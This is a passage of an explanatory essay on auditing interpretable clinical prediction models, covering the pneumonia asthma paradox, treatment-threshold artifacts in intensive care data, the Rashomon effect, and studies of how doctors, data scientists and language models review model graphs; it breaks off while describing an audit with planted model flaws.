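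The heart rate graph looked odd because it was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The authors checked and found no patients in that range. The database apparently recorded every normal heart rate as 0, and 91% of patients had that value. A hospital that entered a healthy patient's true rate of 75 would get a prediction from a part of the curve that wasn't based on any patients.

The age curve is flat up to about 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. The authors suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which in the United States can change a person's health insurance and willingness to seek care. They are less sure about the jump at 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artifact of the fit, since the error bars are wider there. The curve also falls after 100, which the authors attribute to having very few patients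 that old.

The logistic regression could not show either jump, because the project's clinicians had divided age into ranges for that model. One jump fell within the 64–68 range and the other within the 84–88 range.

### Traces of treatment thresholds

The graphs alone don't show which of these oddities come from treatment, so Lengerich and colleagues looked for a way to tell. Doctors often use round numbers to decide on treatment. APACHE II and SOFA, two standard scores for how ill an intensive care patient is, both use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, another waste product that rises when the kidneys fail. The study's central idea is that such cut-offs leave recognisable marks on mortality curves.

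The marks take two forms. One is a discontinuity, where risk changes abruptly at a particular value even though the underlying illness presumably worsens gradually. The other is a non-monotonic curve, where risk rises and then falls as patients get sicker.

An invented example shows how both can arise. Suppose untreated patients' risk rises by five percentage points with each level of a blood measurement, while treated patients have a 12% risk at any level. The table compares a hospital that treats everyone at level 4 or above with one where doctors follow the guideline loosely.

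| Blood level | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Observed risk, strict cut-off at 4 | Share treated under loose guideline | Observed risk, loose guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 12% | 15% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 50% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 12% | 90% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 12% | 100% | 12.0% |

The strict hospital's curve drops at the cut-off, and the other hospital's has a hump. At both hospitals, a model trained on the records would rank patients at level 6 as lower risk than those at level 3, although patients at level 6 would die twice as often without treatment. The example also suggests a way to improve care, because most patients at level 3 go untreated and would do better with treatment.

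Lengerich and his co-authors simulated eight versions of this situation, combining four assumptions about what treatment does (it flattens the risk, limits it, lowers the blood measurement or gives everyone the same benefit) with strict or loose use of a cut-off. All the resulting distortions were discontinuities or non-monotonic curves. The simulations show that cut-offs can produce these shapes, but other causes might too.

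In the pneumonia records, risk rose sharply when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. It also rose steeply as BUN increased from 30 to 40, then leveled off, a pattern that was stronger in men than in women. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, was associated with a lower risk of death.

They then wrote two tests so that a program could search every curve for such marks. To test for a discontinuity, the program replaces the jump with a straight line between the neighbouring points and computes

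T = log-likelihood of the outcomes with the jump − log-likelihood with the straight line

A large positive T means the jump fits the outcomes better. To find non-monotonic curves, the program labels each stretch of the curve as rising or falling and uses a standard statistical method to locate where the direction changes. It keeps only peaks, because a dip usually marks a healthy range, such as creatinine near 1 mg/dL. Both tests use resampling to estimate how certain the result is.

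The researchers applied this approach to three releases of MIMIC, a database of intensive care records collected over three decades at one American hospital. The releases contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. Over time, blood urea nitrogen (BUN) became a much weaker predictor of death, and the jumps in predicted risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though one at 80 remained.

In all three releases, risk rose as blood sodium moved above or below the normal range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as doctors would expect, but unexpectedly fell again above 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records in the latest release show that patients received more water and electrolytes as their sodium passed 150.

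The paradox grew stronger for creatinine. In the latest release, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above 5. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6.

The treatment records make these two cases more persuasive than the asthma story, but they don't prove the cause. For example, some people with very high creatinine may have been on long-term dialysis before admission, and may have come to intensive care with a less dangerous problem than sudden kidney failure. According to the paper, establishing cause would require prospective studies.

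A jump at a round number can also come from the fitting method. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, studied blood pressure in an earlier MIMIC release and saw dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which they attributed to treatment thresholds. But when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Jumps without matching treatment records, such as the one at age 80, therefore deserve less confidence.

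### Loans and criminal defendants

Additive models have also revealed unexpected patterns outside medicine. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted one to loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2007 and 2011. A pair term for year and home ownership showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime housing crisis, than from 2009 onwards. The term reached about 0.2 in log-odds, which raises the odds of default by about 22%. A lender who used the earlier pattern after the crisis would have overestimated the risk of lending to people with mortgages.

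The same researchers examined COMPAS, a commercial score for how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. They trained one transparent model to predict actual reoffending in a Florida county and another to imitate the COMPAS scores. Defendants aged 18 and 19 appeared to be the most likely to reoffend, but the imitation rated them low-risk. It also rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the recorded outcomes justified. These results are limited evidence about COMPAS itself, because the imitation's scores were off by about two points on a ten-point scale, and the data probably lacked some inputs that COMPAS uses.

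According to Tan and colleagues, the main advantage of this approach is that the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand which feature to suspect. Someone who tested only for racial bias would have missed the pattern for teenagers, and no one would have thought to test for the heart rate gap.

### What the graphs leave out

A GA2M has no terms that combine three or more inputs. For example, the risk of death might depend on three conditions that each affect half of all patients independently. Patients with an odd number of them have a 20% risk, and everyone else has a 5% risk. A doctor who knew whether a patient had one or two of the conditions, but not the third, would still estimate the risk at 12.5%. Every curve and heat map would be flat, and the model would predict 12.5% for everyone. A neural network could learn the rule. Adding three-way terms is easy, but 46 inputs form 15,180 triples,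 and people cannot read a three-way term from a single two-dimensional picture.

Real data are seldom this awkward, but a black box does sometimes learn patterns that a transparent model misses. Lou and colleagues tested models on telling the first half of the alphabet from the second, using measurements of printed letters. The error rate was 17.8% for a GAM, 8.6% for a GA2M and 6.2% for a random forest, so the forest had learned something that the pair terms could not express. On several of their other datasets, the GA2M matched or beat the forest. Chang and colleagues found a medical example in one of the MIMIC releases. A random forest predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.860, while the best GAM without pair terms reached 0.835. When a black-box model is clearly more accurate than the transparent one, the transparent model's graphs do not show everything the black box has learned.

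The method used to fit a GAM can also hide a pattern that the GAM's formula allows. Many statisticians fit GAMs with splines, smooth curves that cannot turn sharply. In the MIMIC data, hospitals often hadn't measured how well healthier patients absorbed oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Tree-based curves showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332. The spline couldn't drop that sharply, so it was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk for other patients in that range.

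Methods that favour a few strong inputs can hide a pattern too. On the COMPAS data, Chang and her co-authors compared a model trained on each input in turn with one trained by always picking the input that helps most. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745. The first model showed a clear effect of race, while the second showed almost none because it had captured the same information through correlated inputs. Someone who chose the second model for its slightly higher AUC would have concluded that race hardly mattered.

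Removing an input from the data creates the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues point out that withholding race from a lender's model doesn't stop it from learning racial bias, which spreads across inputs such as income and education and becomes harder to see. Likewise, if the pneumonia records had not included asthma, part of the pattern might have shown up under wheezing, or been spread too thinly across several findings for anyone to notice.

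Readable curves are of little use when the inputs mean nothing to the reader. A reader can interpret a curve for age, but can't learn anything about disease from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray. The same is true of embeddings, the long lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words or images. Caruana's claim that transparent models can match black-box ones covers only tabular data, where each column has its own meaning.

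The last obstacle to understanding a transparent model is its size. Lou and colleagues observed in 2012 that even linear models become hard to understand with hundreds of terms. The 2015 paper describes a GA2M that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It was trained on data from 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs each. Its AUC of 0.783 equals that of the best black-box model in the comparison. But it has 4,456 terms, and reading their graphs at one minute each would take about 74 hours.

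Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that contributed most to the predictions for each of three patients, instead of trying to present the whole model. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. This explains individual predictions well, but a reader would notice a dangerous rule only by looking at a patient it affected.

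They also suggest sorting the terms by importance and reading from the top. The result depends on how one measures importance. A common measure is the standard deviation of a term's score across all patients, which for a yes-or-no condition is

importance = |difference in score| × √(share with the condition × share without)

If 10% of patients have asthma and its odds ratio is 0.8, its importance is 0.223 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.067. A condition that affects one patient in a thousand and halves the predicted odds has an importance of 0.693 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.022. The rare condition would rank far below asthma, even though its rule is much stronger and potentially more dangerous to the roughly 200 people in the readmission data who would have it. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which the authors also mention, would put the rare condition at the top, along with any other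 term that takes an extreme value for a few people by chance.

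## If the transparent model learned the rule, did the neural network learn it too?

The GA2M's curves show what the GA2M learned from the pneumonia records. But in the 1990s the team worried about the neural network, and nobody seems to have published a check of how asthma affected that network's predictions. The claim that it had learned the pattern is an inference from other models trained on the same patients.

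Caruana has stated this inference with varying confidence. In 2015, he and his colleagues wrote that the neural nets had "certainly" learned the pattern. In his conference summary of February 2017, he was "pretty sure" they had, but on chest pain and heart disease he wrote only "We believe". In lecture slides from that August, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), he wrote that the network "probably did, too". None of these accounts cites a test of the network, so the changes in wording reflect his judgement, not new evidence.

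### What the published work says about the network

The network could have learned the asthma pattern, because Cooper and colleagues gave it all 46 findings, including asthma. In their 1997 paper, they measured how well it predicted deaths but didn't examine how it used any particular finding. They also trained ten more networks on new random splits of the patients. Among the 30% of test patients whom a network rated most likely to survive, about 0.9% died on average, and this rate varied little between splits. The networks were therefore consistently accurate, but the paper doesn't report whether they all treated asthma the same way.

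The paper doesn't settle how the logistic regression handled asthma either. It describes a model with 20 of the findings and refers to an earlier publication for the weights. None of the model's nine pair terms involves asthma, which fits Caruana's later account of repairing a single weight.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) came closer to examining directly what a network had learned in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. They trained new networks on the same 14,199 patients. One had eight hidden units, as in 1997, and an AUC of 0.818, while a much larger network had an AUC of 0.822. The researchers then fitted an additive model to each network's predictions, and these models predicted deaths about as well as the networks. This suggests that most of the useful information in the networks could be written as one curve per finding, which is the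 form the asthma effect takes in a GAM. But the researchers single out blood oxygen and breathing rate for discussion, not asthma.

### Why the network probably learned the asthma pattern

Training changes a network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. In the invented example from earlier, 80 of 1,000 asthmatics die. A network that ignores asthma gives each of them the overall risk of 10.7%, and so predicts 107 deaths among them. Lowering the predictions for asthmatics would reduce the error, so each round of training adjusts the weights to lower them, until the network predicts close to 80 deaths. The 1997 network went through its training cases 20,000 times.

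The pattern would also be unlikely to arise by chance. If the asthmatics had the same 11% risk as other patients, about 110 of them would die, with a standard deviation of about 10. Eighty deaths is three standard deviations below that.

Lengerich and colleagues support the inference by stating that the effects of asthma, lung disease and chest pain do not depend on the type of model. If that is right, the case is at least as good for chest pain as for asthma, since chest pain lowered the odds of death more. But they make the claim in a single sentence, and the comparison they describe with neural networks is of accuracy, when two equally accurate models can still treat asthma differently.

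They similarly infer that any accurate model trained on the intensive care records has learned that severely raised blood sodium is less dangerous than moderately raised sodium. But they also note, when explaining their choice of method, that neural networks can miss the abrupt jumps that tree-based models find. The inference is therefore safer for a yes-or-no finding such as asthma than for a jump at one point on a curve. A network can represent the effect of a yes-or-no finding with a simple shift in its score, but to represent a jump, the score must change suddenly between two neighbouring values.

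Small networks can also miss details. Tan and colleagues tested this on 50,000 artificial cases generated from a known formula. The network with eight hidden units had more than three times the error of the larger one, and its curves were roughly the right shape but lacked finer features. On the pneumonia data, the two networks were almost equally accurate, so lack of capacity is probably not a serious objection there.

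### Equally accurate models can use different findings

The argument so far concerns what training tends to do. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a network uses asthma, because the finding contributes so little to overall accuracy. Cooper and colleagues describe their network as a least-squares method, so squared error is a suitable measure. In the invented example, the average squared error is

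without asthma: 0.107 × 0.893 = 0.09555

with asthma: 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.09547

A model that ignores asthma has an error less than 0.1% higher than one that uses it perfectly. Small differences elsewhere in the model could easily make up for this. The pattern can therefore be clear among asthmatics and still barely affect the overall error.

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described how different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs from 30 for a regression, and many of the resulting formulas can fit almost equally well. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions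 with about the same test error.

Researchers now call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set:

Rashomon set = all models whose error is at most (1 + ε) × the lowest error

If the tolerance ε is 0.1%, the set includes the model in the invented example that ignores asthma. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed calculating the least and the most that any model in the set relies on a given input. If the lowest figure for asthma were well above zero, every accurate model of the chosen type would have to use asthma, but in the invented example that figure is zero.

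The pneumonia project's models used between six and 46 findings. The six-finding model included cancer, breathing rate, altered mental state, blood urea nitrogen and blood pH, so it could include at most one of asthma, lung disease and chest pain. Yet over the range the team studied, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. That is a loose standard, since the rates were only a few per cent. The six-finding model also couldn't pick out a low-risk group smaller than 36% of patients. Even so, Cooper and colleagues calculated that reliably telling the other models apart from the logistic regression would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison.

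The models also made different mistakes. The team compared five of them, including the network and the logistic regression, when each selected 30% of the test patients as likely survivors. Between them, the five selected 31 patients who had died. Twelve of these were selected by only one model, and one was selected by all five. When each model selected 60% of patients, the total rose to 144, of whom 58 were selected by only one model and 33 by all five. So models with similar error rates disagreed about which patients were safe to send home. This doesn't prove that they had learned different rules, because patients near a model's cut-off can end up on either side for trivial reasons.

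*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in modern networks. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently in use. The researchers trained copies of a network that differed only in their random starting point. In one experiment, the copies detected diabetic eye disease about equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. If two copies of the same network can differ in this way, so can a rule learner and a network.

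Transparent models fitted to the same data can also differ from each other. Chang and colleagues fitted two additive models to the COMPAS data, and the two gave opposite impressions of whether race mattered. Someone who had fitted only the first would have drawn a different conclusion about what a neural network was likely to have learned from those records than someone who had fitted only the second.

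The form of the data also affects what a network learns. Tan and colleagues trained some pneumonia networks on raw measurements of blood oxygen and breathing rate, and others on the clinicians' categories. The networks trained on categories had curves with steps at the category boundaries, although the patients were the same. The 1997 network received both versions of these findings and could have used either.

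Even a single GA2M can be drawn as different sets of graphs that give the same predictions. Caruana's slides compare this to writing 10x as either 5x + 5x or 100x − 90x. The effect of a finding can appear in its own curve or in the heat maps that include it, so the asthma graph could be flat while a heat map for asthma and age contained the whole effect. The GA2M program is designed to keep effects in the single-finding curves, which makes this less likely, but a reader who checks only the asthma graph is relying on that design.

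The Rashomon set includes every sufficiently accurate model, even those that training is unlikely to produce. A network that ignored asthma would fit almost as well, but the 1997 network received asthma as an input, and training pushed it to use the pattern. The network therefore probably learned the rule too, though the evidence doesn't make this certain.

### Testing the network by changing only the asthma entry

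There was a more direct way to find out. Once someone suspects a particular rule, they can test it without reading the network's weights. They take a patient's record, run it through the network with asthma set to "yes" and again with asthma set to "no", and compare the two predictions:

change = prediction(asthma = yes, everything else the same) − prediction(asthma = no, everything else the same)

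Doing this for all 4,352 test patients takes 8,704 predictions, which is little work for a trained network. If most of the changes are negative, the network treats asthma as protective. The 1997 paper doesn't report this test. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the network learned the asthma rule, and the test would have measured whether it did.

Tan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a network trained on 9,861 credit records. They checked 16 inputs that were supposed to move the prediction in a known direction, and 15 did. The exception was the number of months since a person last opened a credit account. The prediction should have fallen as this number rose, but the network's curve went up. To confirm this, the researchers set the input to a range of values for everyone in the data and recorded the predictions. The prediction increased for 70% of people.

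The other 30% matter too. A network can let an input raise the prediction for some people and lower it for others, so whether it "has the rule" may not have a yes-or-no answer. Averages can hide this. Suppose that setting asthma to "yes" lowers the predicted risk by two percentage points for 70 patients and raises it by four points for 30. The average change is

(70 × −2 + 30 × 4) / 100 = −0.2 points

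Although this looks harmless, the network might recommend sending many of the 70 home. A tester should look at the individual changes, especially for patients near the cut-off for admission.

### Problems with correlated inputs

The test is less reliable when inputs are related to each other, and the pneumonia data contain an extreme case. One of the 46 findings is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. Changing asthma from "no" to "yes" for a patient with none of the ten diseases leaves the disease count at zero, a combination no real patient could have.

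This could make the test miss the rule completely. Imagine two models that are identical except for one term:

model A: −0.2 × asthma

model B: −0.2 × (number of diseases − the other nine diseases added together)

For every real patient, the expression in brackets is 1 if they have asthma and 0 if they don't, so the models agree. But when a tester changes only the asthma entry, model A's score falls by 0.2 and model B's doesn't change. Model B would pass the test while giving asthmatics the same low predictions as model A.

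The tester can avoid this by also raising the disease count by one, and both models' outputs then fall by 0.2. But if a higher disease count by itself also raises the network's predicted risk, the result mixes that effect with asthma's. It is best to run the test with and without this change and report both results. A trained network's weights are unlikely to be as neatly arranged as model B's, though the network could still divide the effect between the entries.

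Less exact relationships cause trouble too. Asthma may occur alongside wheezing and chronic lung disease, so some altered records will describe combinations that are rare in the training data. Training does little to constrain the network's predictions for such records, so the test may reveal little about how it behaves on real patients. Testing only altered records that still resemble real patients reduces this problem but leaves fewer records to test.

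Another check uses only real patients. The tester compares the network's predicted risk for asthmatics with its predicted risk for other patients of similar age and illness. If the predicted risk is lower for asthmatics, they could be sent home more readily, whichever entries the network used to make the predictions. This check would catch model B. But the two groups may still differ in some finding that the tester didn't match, such as blood pressure, and that finding could explain the lower predictions.

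### Rules that the baseline missed

All these tests require someone to already suspect a particular rule. The team worried most about rules it had no reason to suspect, and the transparent model used for comparison helps much less with those.

According to Caruana's 2017 summary, the rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. This may be because the program required each new rule to cover at least one patient not covered by its existing rules. If it already had a rule predicting survival for patients with normal blood pressure, and every patient with chest pain had normal blood pressure, it would discard a rule about chest pain however strong the pattern was. The project's papers don't say whether this happened, but because it could have, the lack of a rule doesn't prove that the data lacked the pattern.

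The final rule sets also left out some findings. The six sets from 1997 used between 35 and 44 of the 46 findings, while the network received all of them. A team that read only one set would have learned nothing about the effects of up to 11 findings.

The records limit what the network could have learned. Pregnancy, Caruana's hypothetical example, isn't among the 46 findings, so a network trained on these patients could at most have used age and sex to learn a lower risk for young women in general. Checking a list of a model's inputs is therefore useful in itself, although it can't rule out indirect patterns like this one.

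Some of the patterns that the baseline missed may also be harmless. What the 2015 paper calls a history of chest pain appears to be what the 1997 paper lists as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. If so, these patients' lower risk might be due less to their already being under medical care, as Caruana suggested, than to the kind of pneumonia that causes such pain. Whether it would be safe to act on the pattern depends on which explanation is right.

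### What extra accuracy means

The 2015 paper also took the network's extra accuracy as a sign that it might have learned additional harmful patterns. This is partly right. If a network predicts deaths better than the baseline on new patients from the same source, some of its predictions must be better than the baseline's.

But the network may do better by estimating the effects of the same findings more precisely, rather than by learning an additional rule. In the project's second dataset, where the gap in AUC was largest, Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 that the best network used all 196 variables, while the logistic regression used 102. They had also trained the network to predict related outcomes alongside the main one, and to rank patients correctly rather than match each outcome. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. If the network did learn additional patterns,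 they could be medically sound, such as a combination of blood tests that indicates a mild infection. A higher AUC under usual care doesn't show whether the network learned such a pattern or one that depends on treatment.

Equal accuracy is not reassuring either. A network could miss one of the baseline's patterns and contain another that the baseline lacks, yet get the same score. A rule about a rare condition would barely affect the score. Suppose one in 1,000 patients has the condition, both among those who died and among those who survived. Only about 0.2% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC would then include such a patient, so the network's predictions for these patients could change its AUC by at most about 0.002.

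### What a baseline can establish about another model

If a transparent model shows that asthmatics died less often than otherwise similar patients, and the same difference appears in patients kept out of training, then the association exists in those records, and any other model trained on them could have learned it. We can be most confident that it did when the effect is large, many patients have the condition, several types of model show the same effect, and no other input could substitute for it.

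Finding nothing suspicious in the baseline is much weaker evidence about the network than finding a suspicious rule. The baseline may have missed a pattern because it was too rare, because it was too abrupt or complicated for the baseline's formula, or because of how the baseline searched. A second baseline of a different type can catch some of these patterns, as the GA2M did twenty years after the rule learner. But it can't show what the network learned from combinations of findings that neither baseline can represent.

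## Do people notice a dangerous rule when they can read the model?

A transparent model prevents harm only if someone reads it, sees that a rule is unsafe for the intended use, and acts on that. This happened in Pittsburgh, but the asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted something every doctor knows. Results have been much more mixed when researchers have given people a transparent model with a known fault.

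### Catching a bad prediction with the weights in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. The participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from the display.

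Anyone could see from the weights that the model wrongly added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the bathrooms added $1.05 million. The researchers wanted to know who would correct the inflated prediction.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights made smaller corrections to its predicted price for an unusual apartment than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared for both apartments. It came back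 in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment. The effect of the red message fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Unlike the Pittsburgh team, these participants used the model on one case after another, and nobody asked them to look for a faulty rule. The researchers did look for faulty rules by reading the weights. They designed the odd apartments after seeing how much the model valued bathrooms, and they write that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights therefore helped them review the model, although it hindered the participants who were using it. Even with a transparent model, a hospital would need someone to review it beforehand, because it would be unwise to rely on doctors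 to catch a bad rule at the bedside.

A later experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), found a small difference in the other direction. The average error was 108.75 for people who could see how the model worked and 115.90 for those who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). Average error over a whole task is also a weak measure of whether people caught the model's worst mistakes.

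### Reading a curve correctly and judging it

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) studied a task much closer to reviewing the pneumonia model. They trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and showed eight of its graphs to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. A team that included clinicians had chosen four graphs that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. After a ten-minute video, each doctor read values off the graphs, judged yes-or-no statements about them, and decided which graphs to include in the final model.

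The doctors could read the graphs. They judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, and typically said they were certain they understood. Medical specialists did best, at 89%, and residents worst, at 78%. The doctors did about as well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others.

But the doctors hardly agreed on which graphs to exclude. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. If ten of the twelve doctors had rejected each of the four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge, and ten had kept each of the other four, alpha would have been 0.40. So the doctors as a group cannot have come close to picking out the four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge.

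The researchers expected low agreement because the question was very open to interpretation. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and said in effect that they would treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. Twelve doctors and eight graphs are also a small sample. Still, the decision to include or exclude a graph is what protects patients, and a hospital could have ended up with a very different model depending on which of these doctors reviewed it.

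*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested people with more training in machine learning, eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Six were given a GAM with its graphs, and five were given a black-box model with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Both models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model then learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the age graph had a spike at 38.

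The researchers asked every participant directly about age and income, and they gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish to test further. Four of the eleven noticed something. The other three planted data faults did worse:

| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age 38 entered for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
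| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of federal job split under three names | 1 of 11 |

That is 11 detections out of a possible 44, yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several professionals accepted faults that were visible in the graphs in front of them. The counts don't show how much the GAM's graphs helped, because they combine users of both tools and nobody worked without one.

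### Why a reader lets a bad rule pass

People can miss a dangerous rule because there is too much to read. The readmission model with 4,456 terms is an extreme case, but smaller models are demanding too. Hegselmann and colleagues could have used 714 inputs, which would have produced 714 curves and more than 254,000 possible pairs. They cut the inputs to 34 and the pairs to 34 so that doctors could review the model in a reasonable time. This lowered the AUC to 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GA2M with all the inputs.

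Even when there are only a few graphs, a reviewer may not be able to judge each one separately. The intensive care data included a score for how conscious a patient is, along with the three component scores that add up to it, and each of the four had its own curve. To see how the model treated consciousness overall, a reviewer would have had to judge all four curves together.

People can also trust a clear display more than they should. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, one participant with the GAM saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For about half of the respondents, the researchers scrambled the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model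 than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion and rated it just as ready for use. Of all respondents, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment, and fewer than 2% could accurately describe what the score on a single-input graph meant.

Some of the survey's results favored transparent models. People with the GAM read their graphs more accurately than people with SHAP, and lost more confidence when the graphs were scrambled. More experienced people were also less willing to deploy the model. One participant with only two months of experience worried about the spike because people would soon age out of that group.

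People also easily find explanations for what a model shows them. One survey participant approved of a model that rated widowed people as likelier to have high incomes, on the grounds that they inherit assets. An inheritance isn't a salary, but the participant accepted the explanation and looked no further. Experts can do this too. Caruana and his co-authors suggested retirement as a possible reason for the jump in pneumonia risk at 67. They may be right, but a reader could have found an equally good reason for a jump at 62 or 70.

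The Pittsburgh doctors recognized the danger of the asthma rule because they attributed the pattern to aggressive treatment. Had they thought only of Caruana's other explanation, that asthmatics come in early, they might have considered the same rule safe. A believable explanation for a pattern doesn't settle whether doctors can act on it.

The most basic obstacle is that readers need some idea of what a graph should look like before they can notice that it is wrong. As a participant told Kaur and her co-authors, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" the output. A doctor has firm expectations about asthma but almost none about the exact shape of the curve for blood sodium. Engineers face the same limit. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a model that predicts how far the ground slides sideways in an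 earthquake. Its developers used domain knowledge to correct the learned curves, but only for the inputs whose physics they understood.

### Dangerous rules that look right

Readers tend to check whether a finding moves the risk in the expected direction. A dangerous rule can pass that check easily.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that young pneumonia patients without asthma have a 5% risk of death under usual care. Young asthmatics have a 6% risk because hospitals treat them aggressively, but 15% of them would die if doctors sent them home. An accurate model would learn that asthma multiplies the odds of death by 1.21. A doctor who read this would see that asthma raises the risk, as expected, and find nothing wrong. But if the hospital sent home every patient with a predicted risk below 10%, the young asthmatics would be among them, and 90 more of every 1,000 would die than under usual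 care.

This is the same error as in the original story, but in that case treatment worked so well that asthmatics' risk fell below average, which reversed the sign of the effect. If treatment had worked slightly less well, the rule would have looked normal and might still have been deadly. To catch the error here, a reader would have to know that 1.21 is too small, which takes much more knowledge than noticing a wrong sign.

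A false rule can also exaggerate a risk that readers already believe in. If doctors treated pneumonia patients over 85 less aggressively, worse care would cause part of the jump in risk at 86. A hospital that read the jump as a fact about old age might conclude that these patients had little to gain from treatment. Caruana and his co-authors noticed the jump because it was abrupt. If care had tapered off gradually from 75, the curve would have risen smoothly, and most readers would have attributed it to normal ageing.

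So the dangerous rules that readers have found are a biased sample, mostly ones with a surprising sign or an odd shape. Nobody knows how many dangerous but plausible rules readers have approved. A review that finds no problems is good evidence that a model has no absurd rules about familiar findings, but weak evidence that it has no subtler dangerous ones.

### Language models as readers

*LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a language model to review GAMs. A language model can review 50 graphs without fatigue, and it was trained on far more medical text than any one doctor has read. Since a GAM consists of separate graphs, a program can pass them to the language model one at a time and combine its comments, so the whole GAM doesn't have to fit in one prompt. The language model looks for anomalies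 that contradict what it learned in training, suggests reasons for them, and proposes repairs.

The 2023 paper demonstrates this with examples from healthcare, which can show that a language model is able to flag a strange curve but not how often it misses rules or raises false alarms. A follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on baseline tasks using 31 graphs, some of them from models trained on the pneumonia data. Nobody has released those data on the internet, so the language models could not have memorised them, but their training text could have included papers that describe the data, including the famous story about asthma. A language model that flags the asthma curve may therefore be recalling that story, and might not do as well on a rule that nobody has written about.

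Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, carried out a proper test with known answers. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, and trained a logistic regression, a GA2M, an ensemble of boosted trees and a neural network for each of two outcomes. That gave them eight clean models. From each they made three flawed copies:

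- In one, they lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of patients, such as people over a certain age who also had a particular symptom.
- In another, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that a dangerous sign appeared to protect patients.
- In the third, they added a sudden step of 1 in log-odds at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

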